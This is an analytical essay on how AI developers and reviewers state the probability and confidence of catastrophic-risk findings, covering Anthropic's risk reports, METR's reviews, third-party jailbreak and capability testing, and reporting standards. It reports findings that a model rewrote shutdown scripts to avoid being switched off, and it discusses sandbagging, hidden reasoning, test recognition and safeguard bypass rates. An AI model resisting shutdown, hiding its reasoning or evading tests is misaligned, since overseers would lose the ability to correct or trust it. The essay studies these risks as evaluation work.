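People can also drop a statement of confidence when they shorten a text. According to thezvi, Anthropic held that expected harm from unknown situation-dependent misalignment was low, "with less confidence than Claim 3", its claim about pervasive misalignment. The heading for the situation-dependent claim ends at "is low" in the report's table of contents.

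### Counting the same doubt once

The August report handles doubt differently in its two "low" ratings, which makes them hard to compare. The rating for misalignment already includes an allowance for doubt. For automated research, Anthropic expressed its doubt in a separate remark. If that rating also includes an allowance, a reader who raises it because of the remark will count the same doubt twice. If it doesn't, the expected harm is higher than the rating suggests, and the two dangers aren't equally risky despite sharing a label.

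The move from "very low" in February suggests either that the rating for automated research includes some allowance for the arguments being wrong, or that models had become more capable. Anthropic could settle this by giving two figures for each danger, as in this example with invented numbers: "Our arguments support a risk below 0.01%. Allowing for the chance that they are wrong, we put it at 0.1%, and most of the difference comes from saturated tests." The theory in an earlier section favours giving both figures over giving either alone, because a decision maker then has the number to act on and can see how much further testing might lower it.

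### Findings from outside testers

Groups that test other companies' models tend to report less about risk and more about measurements. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) covers an open-weight Chinese model in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance, but it had no part in designing the assessment and could not veto the findings.

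In its summary, Concordia ranks the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. The summary includes no probability of harm, overall risk level or confidence rating. Such a comparison can help someone decide whether one more open model makes much difference. It doesn't measure absolute danger, because the reference models may be dangerous themselves, and it goes out of date as soon as a new one appears. Concordia also warned that weaker capabilities "do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk". When its testers adapted their attacks to the model's defences, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

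Concordia's wording is stronger for some areas than for others. It wrote that DeepSeek's model "may reduce knowledge barriers" for certain biology tasks, but that it "cannot" carry out a complete cyberattack on a live target by itself. "Cannot" is a strong word for a failed test, particularly since the testers used the model only through DeepSeek's API. An attacker can retrain an open-weight model, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, and might get further. "Did not, in 40 attempts with our tools" (the number is invented) would be less quotable, but readers could apply the bounds from the section on failed tests to it.

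UK AISI handled a similar problem better when it reported that models were still improving when they reached its token cap. Readers therefore know that the scores are too low, though nobody knows by how much.

Concordia was more careful about loss of control. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off; with guardrails, the rate was 12%. The testers also checked their logs for refusals, shortcuts and signs that the model had recognised the test. They often found signs of recognition in the shutdown test and in another on agents' misbehaviour, and advised caution in interpreting both. Recognising the test might have made the model behave better, or it might have led the model to act out an obviously artificial scenario. The direction of the error is therefore unknown, and Concordia was right to lower its confidence without adjusting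 the 40% figure.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, comes closest to reporting only measurements. Its front page gives no risk levels or confidence ratings. The tracker covers 78 model releases and describes its misuse scores as the "chance of a break within one attempt". For attacks seeking help with chemical weapons, it lists 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%.

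These numbers are clear but easy to misread as probabilities of harm. Each is only the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, which is one factor in the rough formula from the opening section. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 51% chance of getting past the chemical safeguards at least once for Astra, and a 95% chance for Neon.

Results from Gray Swan's own competition in November 2026 suggest, however, that tries aren't independent. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, or with 2.8% of messages. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Many of the rest may have sent only a few messages, but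 skill and persistence must account for much of the difference. The average rate therefore overstates a typical beginner's chances and understates an expert's, so risk assessors need to know which of them is likely to want a weapon.

### The write-ups compared

The table shows how each finding deals with probability, confidence and the weaknesses of its tests.

| Write-up | Probability or risk level | Confidence | Main grounds | Test weaknesses discussed |
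|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February, automated research | "Very low" | None for the rating | Tests, a staff survey and the trend in progress | Elicitation, through future tools; coverage, through the use of a proxy field |
| Anthropic, February, novel weapons | "Low" | "Substantial uncertainty", inside the rating | The model could not yet help expert teams | The danger itself is hard to foresee |
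| Anthropic, August, automated research | "Low" | Lower than in earlier reports | Progress had not doubled | Saturation |
| Anthropic, August, misalignment | "Low", from arguments for "very low" | Inside the rating | Several claims with verbal probabilities | Covert capabilities and evaluation awareness |
| OpenAI on Astra, August, as Axios reported it | None: it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities | Inside the finding | None reported | None reported |
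| Concordia AI, summary | None: weaker than leading models | None | Test scores and attacks on safeguards | Refusals, shortcuts and evaluation awareness |
| Gray Swan, front page | None: success rates per attempt | None | Benchmarks and public competitions | Leaks into training data, which it prevents by keeping test items private |

No row contains a numerical probability of harm or a level of confidence in the verdict that a reader could place on a scale. Anthropic had come closer in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic outcomes from misaligned models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Their grounds were that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and lacked the skill to carry out complex sabotage undetected. They were "moderately confident" in these grounds, which is vague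 but still gives a level of confidence. The later statements that confidence is lower than last time don't give a starting level, so a reader in August 2026 can't tell whether the company has gone from very sure to fairly sure or from fairly sure to guessing.

The risk levels have a similar weakness, because a small rise in risk may not change the label. According to *Section 2*, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview in April as very low, but higher than for previous models. Anyone who compared only the labels from October, February and April would have missed the increase.

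### Precautionary classification

Companies have used the phrase "cannot rule out" to act without settling how likely it is that a model has a dangerous capability. The practice became prominent in May 2025 with Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI took a similar approach in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a web browser and other tools. It applied the safeguards for its "High" capability level without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

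A simple calculation shows why this can be sensible. Let *C* be the cost of safeguards, including legitimate requests that they block, and *L* the expected loss that they would prevent if the model is in fact capable. If *p* is the probability that it is capable, the safeguards are worth having when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

If the loss from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards is 100 times the cost of the safeguards, a developer should apply them at any probability of danger above 1%. An expensive trial to learn whether the probability is 5% or 60% wouldn't change the decision. A precautionary classification also protects the public from the errors that tests are most prone to, since elicitation gaps and sandbagging both make a dangerous model look safe.

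The classification works poorly as a finding because readers learn only that the developer thinks *p* is above some unpublished cut-off, and they can't see any later increase. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and in 2026 it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 "may" cross a similar threshold. The wording hardly changed, although the probability had presumably risen a great deal, since Mythos 5.1 scored far above human experts on a virology test. A developer that has already applied the safeguards also has less reason to pay for the uplift study that would replace "may" with a number.

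That number matters when someone else has to decide how to respond. A government planning its vaccine stockpile, or a company that makes synthetic DNA, would respond differently to 5% and 60%. The number also matters at higher thresholds, where a developer may have no adequate safeguard to apply. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level above "High", and it requires safeguards for models at that level even during development. When OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra in August 2026, it slowed the release, Axios reported. A delay costs far more than a filter, so *C*/*L* is higher, and whether the delay is worthwhile may depend on whether *p* is 5% or 60%.

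Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Readers could infer roughly how close the model was to the critical level and that a successor might reach it, but they had no probability for either.

Precautionary classification also makes a developer rely more on its safeguards than on its capability tests. The developer assumes the model is dangerous and trusts its filters to work, and Anthropic was partly wrong about its filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. In February 2026, while the filters were still off for those chats, Anthropic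 gave known weapons a rating of "very low but not negligible". Anthropic revised the rating in August, and the security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the category among those that moved up, though no higher than "low".

No confidence label could have reflected the gap, because the assessors didn't know about it. But Anthropic had listed its filters among the grounds for the February rating, so once the gap became known, outsiders could see which rating it undermined and in which direction. They couldn't have done that if Anthropic had published only "very low, high confidence".

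## Independent reviews of developers' reports

Outsiders can look for weak points in a developer's stated grounds for a rating, but they can check those grounds only if they see the evidence. Anthropic has shown METR much of the evidence behind its risk reports, including material it withheld from the public. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of these reports, dated between October 2025 and November 2026. In each review, METR accepted Anthropic's view of the catastrophic risk but had reservations.

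| Review | What METR could see | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, internal records, written answers, staff interviews | Three significant issues, none of which changed the conclusion |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | Several weak subclaims |
| May 2026: automated research | The report and non-public materials | The evidence did not establish the conclusion |
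| October 20, 2026: misalignment | The internal risk report only | Doubts about the methodology |
| November 5, 2026: automated research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic's pilot report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded the main claims on three scales: whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. On the first two scales, "sufficient" meant at most minor issues, "non-critical" meant at least one significant issue that did not invalidate the key conclusion,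 and "critical" meant an issue serious enough for METR to reject that conclusion.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion but graded both the evidence and the reasoning behind it "non-critical". It only "mostly" agreed with two supporting claims, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR gave no "critical" grades.

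Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would need to plan its deception in its written reasoning, where overseers would probably notice. METR thought a model could learn in training to leave out such thoughts and act on a bad goal with little or no explicit reasoning. It also thought Opus 4 might recognise a test without reasoning about it, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests weaker evidence than the company claimed. METR's other significant complaint was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR thought current systems might manage either if a company took no precautions.

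METR wrote that these doubts "slightly reduced our confidence in the bottom line". But a model that hides its goals can only raise the risk, so under Dethier's rule METR should also have raised its probability a little. Readers can't tell whether it did, because "very low" covers too wide a range. METR also used its labels inconsistently, agreeing in its summary that the risk was "low" and in its table of conclusions that it was "very low".

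The review may have been most useful because it led Anthropic to correct its report. METR had asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions, such as that no one had seen the model deliberately underperform during training. Anthropic at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had only read the report would have had no reason to doubt the original answer.

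METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist or directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had grown between models. It had planned to compare the answers with what employees said in private interviews, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

OpenAI completed a similar checklist for GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements of the model weren't misleading. The scores stayed the same, which shows that evidence can change confidence in a result without changing the result.

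Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and made no changes. METR also assessed the passages Anthropic had removed from its own public report. It considered the redactions small and reasonable, and said the only ones that mattered to its assessment were estimates of the growth in computing power and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems between drafts. The published report was therefore better than the one Anthropic first wrote, and METR's fairly favourable grades are weak evidence of the quality of reports that nobody reviews.

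In their reply, Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with METR and with a parallel review by another Anthropic team, though they did not endorse every concern. They wrote that the exercise had led the company to change its training so that overseers could monitor a model's reasoning more easily. METR also asked that future reports identify which evidence, if wrong, would change the conclusion. That would give readers much of what Friedman and Zeckhauser call responsiveness.

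### Claude Opus 4.6 and the weeks without an incident

In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but thought several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main worry was that Anthropic's alignment assessment might not be sensitive enough, because the model's ability to recognise tests could have weakened the results and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of.

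Besides Anthropic's report, METR used its own measurement of the length of tasks the model could complete and preliminary results from several unreleased tests. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities.

The strength of the evidence from those weeks without a noticeable incident depends on the kind of misalignment. Suppose the probability of a hidden dangerous tendency is 2%. If such a tendency had an 80% chance of causing a noticeable incident in that time, the absence of one lowers the probability to 0.4%. If the model would wait for a better opportunity, the chance of an incident might be only 5%, and its absence would lower the probability only to 1.9%. METR was mainly worried about misbehaviour that tests fail to reveal, and the weeks without an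 incident provide the least evidence against the most careful forms of it.

The evidence also came too late to inform the decision to release the model. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's February report at the time should have had less confidence in the same rating than METR had in March.

### The survey that could not support "very low"

METR distinguished most clearly between a developer's conclusion and its evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February case on automated research. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. Its agreement depended on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

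Much of the review concerns Anthropic's survey of 16 staff members. By the company's count, none of them thought that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

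Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. With 16 noes from 16 people, the formula for zero successes gives an upper limit of 17.1% on the share of similar staff who would say yes, so even 16 real noes would have been compatible with one colleague in six saying yes. The limit is 18.1% with 15 noes from 15 people, and 26.4% with 15 noes and one yes. The mistake hardly matters if the missing person forgot to reply, but it matters more if they skipped the question because they found it a close call.

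METR's broader objection was that AI could speed up research substantially long before it replaced any researchers, and that this could also contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's own survey, in which the median respondent reported a doubling of productivity, supports this objection. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. In this model, the reported doubling of productivity would speed up discovery by about 41% without replacing any researchers.

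METR recommended a larger sample, different framing, more finely graded answers, and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning. Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the revised version too. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR published both reviews and told readers to use the original. This is a good rule, because readers who see only a review of the corrected report can't tell what evidence the company had been willing to rely on. With both reviews, they can see that METR accepts Anthropic's conclusion but rejects the evidence Anthropic used to reach it. A policymaker should draw different lessons from these two verdicts, because an argument that happened to give the right answer for Opus 4.6 may give the wrong one for a stronger model.

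### Two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed the August 2026 report in two parts, with very different access for each. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

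Anthropic had the right to redact this review or veto its publication but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments and did not change its conclusions. The veto right still weakens the evidence a little, because the public might never have known about a harsher review if Anthropic had blocked it. Limited access is a bigger weakness, because a reviewer with only the report can find gaps in the reasoning but will rarely discover, as METR did in 2025, that a stated fact is wrong.

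METR saw much more on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's access from August 12 to October 29, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and conversations with researchers. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. On November 5, it published a review of the August section and a separate estimate of how much faster Anthropic was now improving its models.

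The public and private versions of Anthropic's report help explain why METR disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

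METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A small calculation supports this. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 20%, the probability that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 47%. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that probability somewhat. A reader who saw "not yet" could easily have assumed a probability closer to 5%.

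Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The public part of their case relies on Anthropic's index of general capability, which had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

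That analysis included some unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who tracked only public releases would have underestimated the acceleration.

Anthropic's staff gave a much larger figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it needn't conflict with a factor of 2. In Cotra's model, progress depends on both better methods and the computing power used for training, and faster labour is only one input to better methods. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. She estimates that doubling overall progress today might require researchers to work about ten times faster.

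Whether a factor of 2 crosses the threshold depends on which earlier rate of progress is used for comparison. Cotra describes the threshold in Anthropic's policy as twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. METR compared recent progress with an earlier average, which included a relatively slow period for Anthropic before late 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above that average, METR's factor of 2 would be 1.67 under the policy's definition. But the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, so the company could cross the threshold before it measures a doubling. Cotra thinks it has already crossed the threshold, and notes that Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" it.

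The cause is uncertain too. METR judged that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, roughly 80% by its subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

### What readers could not see

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the group could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Most readers therefore cannot check much of that evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

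Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that he acknowledged the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

A reader should therefore be less confident in the estimate than METR is. METR was unsure because much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to allow for that uncertainty and for the chance that METR misjudged the evidence. News coverage can leave out both kinds of doubt. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the finding as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without a range.

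Readers sometimes depend less on the reviewer, even when the reviewer has seen confidential material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Evidence about capabilities is probably harder to publish than evidence about safeguards or incidents when the capability results would also show competitors how to improve their models.

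### A critic with no special access

A reviewer can also find serious problems from public documents alone. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined the published tests behind companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. His main complaint was that companies reported strong results without explaining why those results indicated safety.

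OpenAI's o3 was his clearest case. The company reported four biology tests. The model did so well on one that OpenAI described it as reaching saturation, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats but could not yet do so. It did not say what result would have changed that conclusion.

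Anthropic's reasoning about hacking was just as hard to follow. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of three simulated network challenges. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" on all three, yet it ruled out dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently help people through the key stages of making a weapon. Its evidence was six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

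Stein-Perlman also found signs of large elicitation gaps. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. He called these examples cherry-picked because public information didn't permit a systematic analysis. They show that such gaps occurred at major companies, but not how common they were.

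He accepted that Meta's model had no dangerous hacking ability but rejected the company's reason for saying so. A year later, METR, which had far more access, also accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report but rejected the reasoning behind it.

None of the comments under the post is identified as a company's reply. One commenter defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a high score means less than it seems to. This argument could justify OpenAI's conclusion about o3, but OpenAI had left it out. The commenter also agreed that Anthropic's lack of transparency about its reasoning was a problem.

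### One reviewer and one developer

METR accepted the risk level in all five reviews of Anthropic's reports, but this is weak evidence that disagreement is rare. Even if the reviews were independent, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of disagreement would be 45%. They aren't independent, because the same organisation reviewed the same company, sometimes using material from an earlier review. Anthropic also chose to invite the reviews, so they provide little evidence about developers that don't invite them.

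Even when METR and Anthropic agree, both could be making the same mistake, particularly since they use some of the same evidence and methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of assessing the risk of losing control over AI is still young and has no settled methods for a reviewer to apply. Unlike a financial auditor, who can compare accounts with an agreed standard, METR has to decide for itself what would count as enough evidence for "very low".

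Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR's staff would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

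Some facts count against the suspicion that METR favours Anthropic. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses significant amounts of free computing credit from the companies. It found the February evidence inadequate, and its November findings were less favourable to Anthropic than the company's public wording. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds. None of this resolves Gyges's point about authority, since METR can see only what Anthropic agrees to show it.

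Anthropic changed the terms in October 2026. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. For the November documents, Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and it could give one of them the same private evidence as METR. Each group would then rate the risk and the evidence separately before seeing the other's ratings. Widely different ratings would show readers that the verdict depended heavily on who did the review.

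## Proposed reporting rules and how decisions would use them

Two sets of rules cover how developers report tests for dangerous capabilities: STREAM, a voluntary standard researchers proposed in 2025, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice. Neither requires a separate confidence rating, but both require much of the information assessors would need to give one.

### What STREAM requires

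McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 criteria for a good report in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They refined the criteria with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, so it leaves out uplift studies. It also covers only the reporting, so a developer with poor tests can meet every criterion if the report lets readers see how poor the tests are.

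Several criteria concern the strength of the evidence. Developers should report:

- which scores on each test would indicate that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test
- how they elicited the model's performance, including prompts, tools, token limits and any further training
- a confidence interval for each score, and the number of runs behind it
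- how much each test or other source contributed to the conclusion
- which results would have changed the conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance
- how long the safety team had to consider the results, and any notable disagreements about them

No criterion covers the developer's confidence in its overall conclusion or a numerical probability of harm. The closest criterion covers how much each source of evidence contributed. In a sample answer, McCaslin and colleagues label a trial with novices "primary evidence" and a multiple-choice test "supporting evidence". These labels rank a developer's sources against each other, so a developer with only weak tests would still have one labeled "primary evidence".

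In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM, which they had helped write, to score the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report met 16 fully or in part. Scores for individual tests were lower. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while Google DeepMind never met more than 5 of 19.

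None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No developer fully described its elicitation, gave an example question, or stated which results would have changed its conclusion. Readers therefore lacked most of what they needed to judge whether a reassuring result came from a weak model or a weak test.

A detail missing from OpenAI's report on o3 hid a gain in ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, each scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably saturated, but a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

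Developers have some good reasons not to report everything. Elicitation details can help attackers or competitors, and a company that weighs all its evidence together may find it hard to say in advance which results would change its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers show sensitive details to an independent group that can vouch for them publicly. They also suggest that developers register an indicative set of worrying results, which they could later revise with an explanation. Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports, and had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

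### What the EU code requires

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

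Under the code, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though they may do so in words. They don't have to rate their confidence in the estimate. Instead, they must account for weak evidence by including a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must cover uncertainties such as elicitation gaps and the accuracy of similar past assessments. If developers cannot find a qualified outside evaluator, they must also account for the uncertainty this adds.

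Developers must explain to the AI Office why they consider the risk acceptable, describe the safety margin, and list the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update the report. METR asked Anthropic for something similar in 2025.

The code is also stricter than STREAM about the tests themselves. Evaluators must use methods that reduce the risk of sandbagging, and their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, whereas SecureBio had 15 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

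The code doesn't specify how large the safety margin should be. One developer could halve the risk it accepts because its tests were weak, while another could reduce it by 1%. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the rules leave developers so much discretion that their biological evaluations are hard to compare. Martino Lena adds that developers don't have to disclose their decisions about what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because developers have to publish only a summary, and only when publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk.

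### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, such as "deploying this model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk", which doesn't show how confident the reader should be in it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify that confidence for an argument that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks.

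They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering. Assessors check that the argument is logically sound and search for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt part of it. They can also estimate a probability for each basic claim and combine these into an overall figure.

Suppose the conclusion depends on *k* claims, and the assessors have confidence *c* in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all of them are true is the product, *c*^*k*. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1, which gives 1 − *k*(1 − *c*). This is a lower bound even if the claims are related. With seven claims at 95% each, the product is 70% and the lower bound is 65%.

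To reach 95% overall, each of the seven claims needs

0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3% by the first method, or 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 99.3% by the second.

Barrett and colleagues got this result for a small fragment of a safety case and doubted that assessors could reach such confidence in claims about the future. An argument with 50 claims would need about 99.9% confidence in each. Separate arguments for the same claim could help, but they would help less if they shared an assumption, as Anthropic's four lines of evidence on misalignment did.

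Someone also has to supply the probabilities. In a Delphi panel, experts give separate estimates, learn what the others think and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues propose a panel made up entirely of language models. Outsiders could rerun such a panel, unlike a developer's private judgement, and its reasoning might also be easier to inspect.

A panel of language models can give reproducible answers that are wrong. The models learn from much of the same text, so their errors probably overlap, and their agreement may be weak evidence. By the correction that Kaur applies to related test questions, ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts. The models would also have only the evidence that someone chose to give them, and a developer might use its own models to assess whether its models are dangerous.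 Before anyone relies on such a panel, researchers should test it on questions with known answers and compare it with human experts.

Barrett and colleagues are sceptical about the numbers but recommend the process, mainly because it produces better safety cases. A developer can rank the doubts by how much each would lower confidence, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve, then address the highest-ranked doubts first.

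### One finding, written two ways

Suppose a developer has tested a model called Larch 2. The developer's policy requires stronger biological safeguards for any model with more than a 10% probability of significantly helping novices make biological weapons. If the developer reported only a risk level, it might write, "We assess the risk that Larch 2 will help novices make biological weapons as low."

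The same finding in two parts, with reasons, might look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Probability** | We put the probability that Larch 2, without safeguards, would significantly help novices at 3 to 12%, with a best estimate of 6%. By "significantly help" we mean at least doubling the share of novices who complete our harmless laboratory tasks. These figures already allow for the elicitation gap we expect. |
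| **Confidence** | Our confidence in this range is low. |
| **Grounds** | The model scored slightly below experts on a virology test and failed all 40 attempts at a long planning task. We used a version that does not refuse. Two of our seven reviewers put the probability above 10%. |
| **Main gap** | No novice has used the model in a laboratory, so we do not know how its written advice would affect practical work. |
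| **What would change it** | A two-month trial with novices. A positive result would raise our estimate to about 34%, and a negative one would lower it to about 1.4%. |

The last row assumes that the trial would catch 80% of capable models and wrongly flag 10% of the others:

P(capable | positive) = (0.06 × 0.8) / (0.06 × 0.8 + 0.94 × 0.1) ≈ 34%

P(capable | negative) = (0.06 × 0.2) / (0.06 × 0.2 + 0.94 × 0.9) ≈ 1.4%

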